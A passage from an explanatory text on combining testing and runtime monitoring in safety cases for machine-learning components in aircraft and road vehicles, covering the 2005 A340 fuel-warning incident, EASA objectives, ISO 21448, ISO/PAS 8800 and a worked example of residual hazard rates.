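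Efforts to avoid false alarms can cause a monitor to miss real hazards. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. This rule made the warning depend on the computers whose failure it should have revealed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, and suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This would have raised the alarm much earlier and would rarely raise a false one.

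### One safety argument for both

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Engineers can use it to combine testing and monitoring when neither is sufficient alone. For a taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it leaves the taxiway less than once in a given number of hours. Engineers would use random tests to estimate how often the network makes hazardous errors after repair. They would then measure how many of those errors the monitor detects, how often the fallback succeeds, and how often the monitor raises false alarms in ordinary operation. They would also have to look for anything that could make the network and the monitor fail together, such as a camera that both depend on.

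The argument must not count the same evidence twice, for example by using the same generated failures both to tune the monitor and to measure its detection rate.

Regulators and standards bodies also combine the two methods. He and Schumann list objectives from guidelines by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Under these objectives, developers have to evaluate the trained network on test data, then decide whether the evidence from training and testing is sufficient or the system needs more measures to reduce risk. A runtime monitor with a fallback is one such measure.

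Under ISO 21448, developers of road vehicles should identify conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, test in known scenarios, look for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers the period after release, when new hazards may be discovered. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable data, verification, an assurance argument and safety measures during operation. Neither document specifies how much risk reduction should come from testing and how much from monitoring.

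A team can also use a combined argument to find where further work would help most. With the invented values, both methods together leave 2.2 hazards per 10,000 images. Raising the share of errors that testing removes from 50% to 60% would lower this to 1.96, a fallback that always worked would lower it to 2.0, and halving the false-alarm rate without losing any detections would lower it to 1.7.
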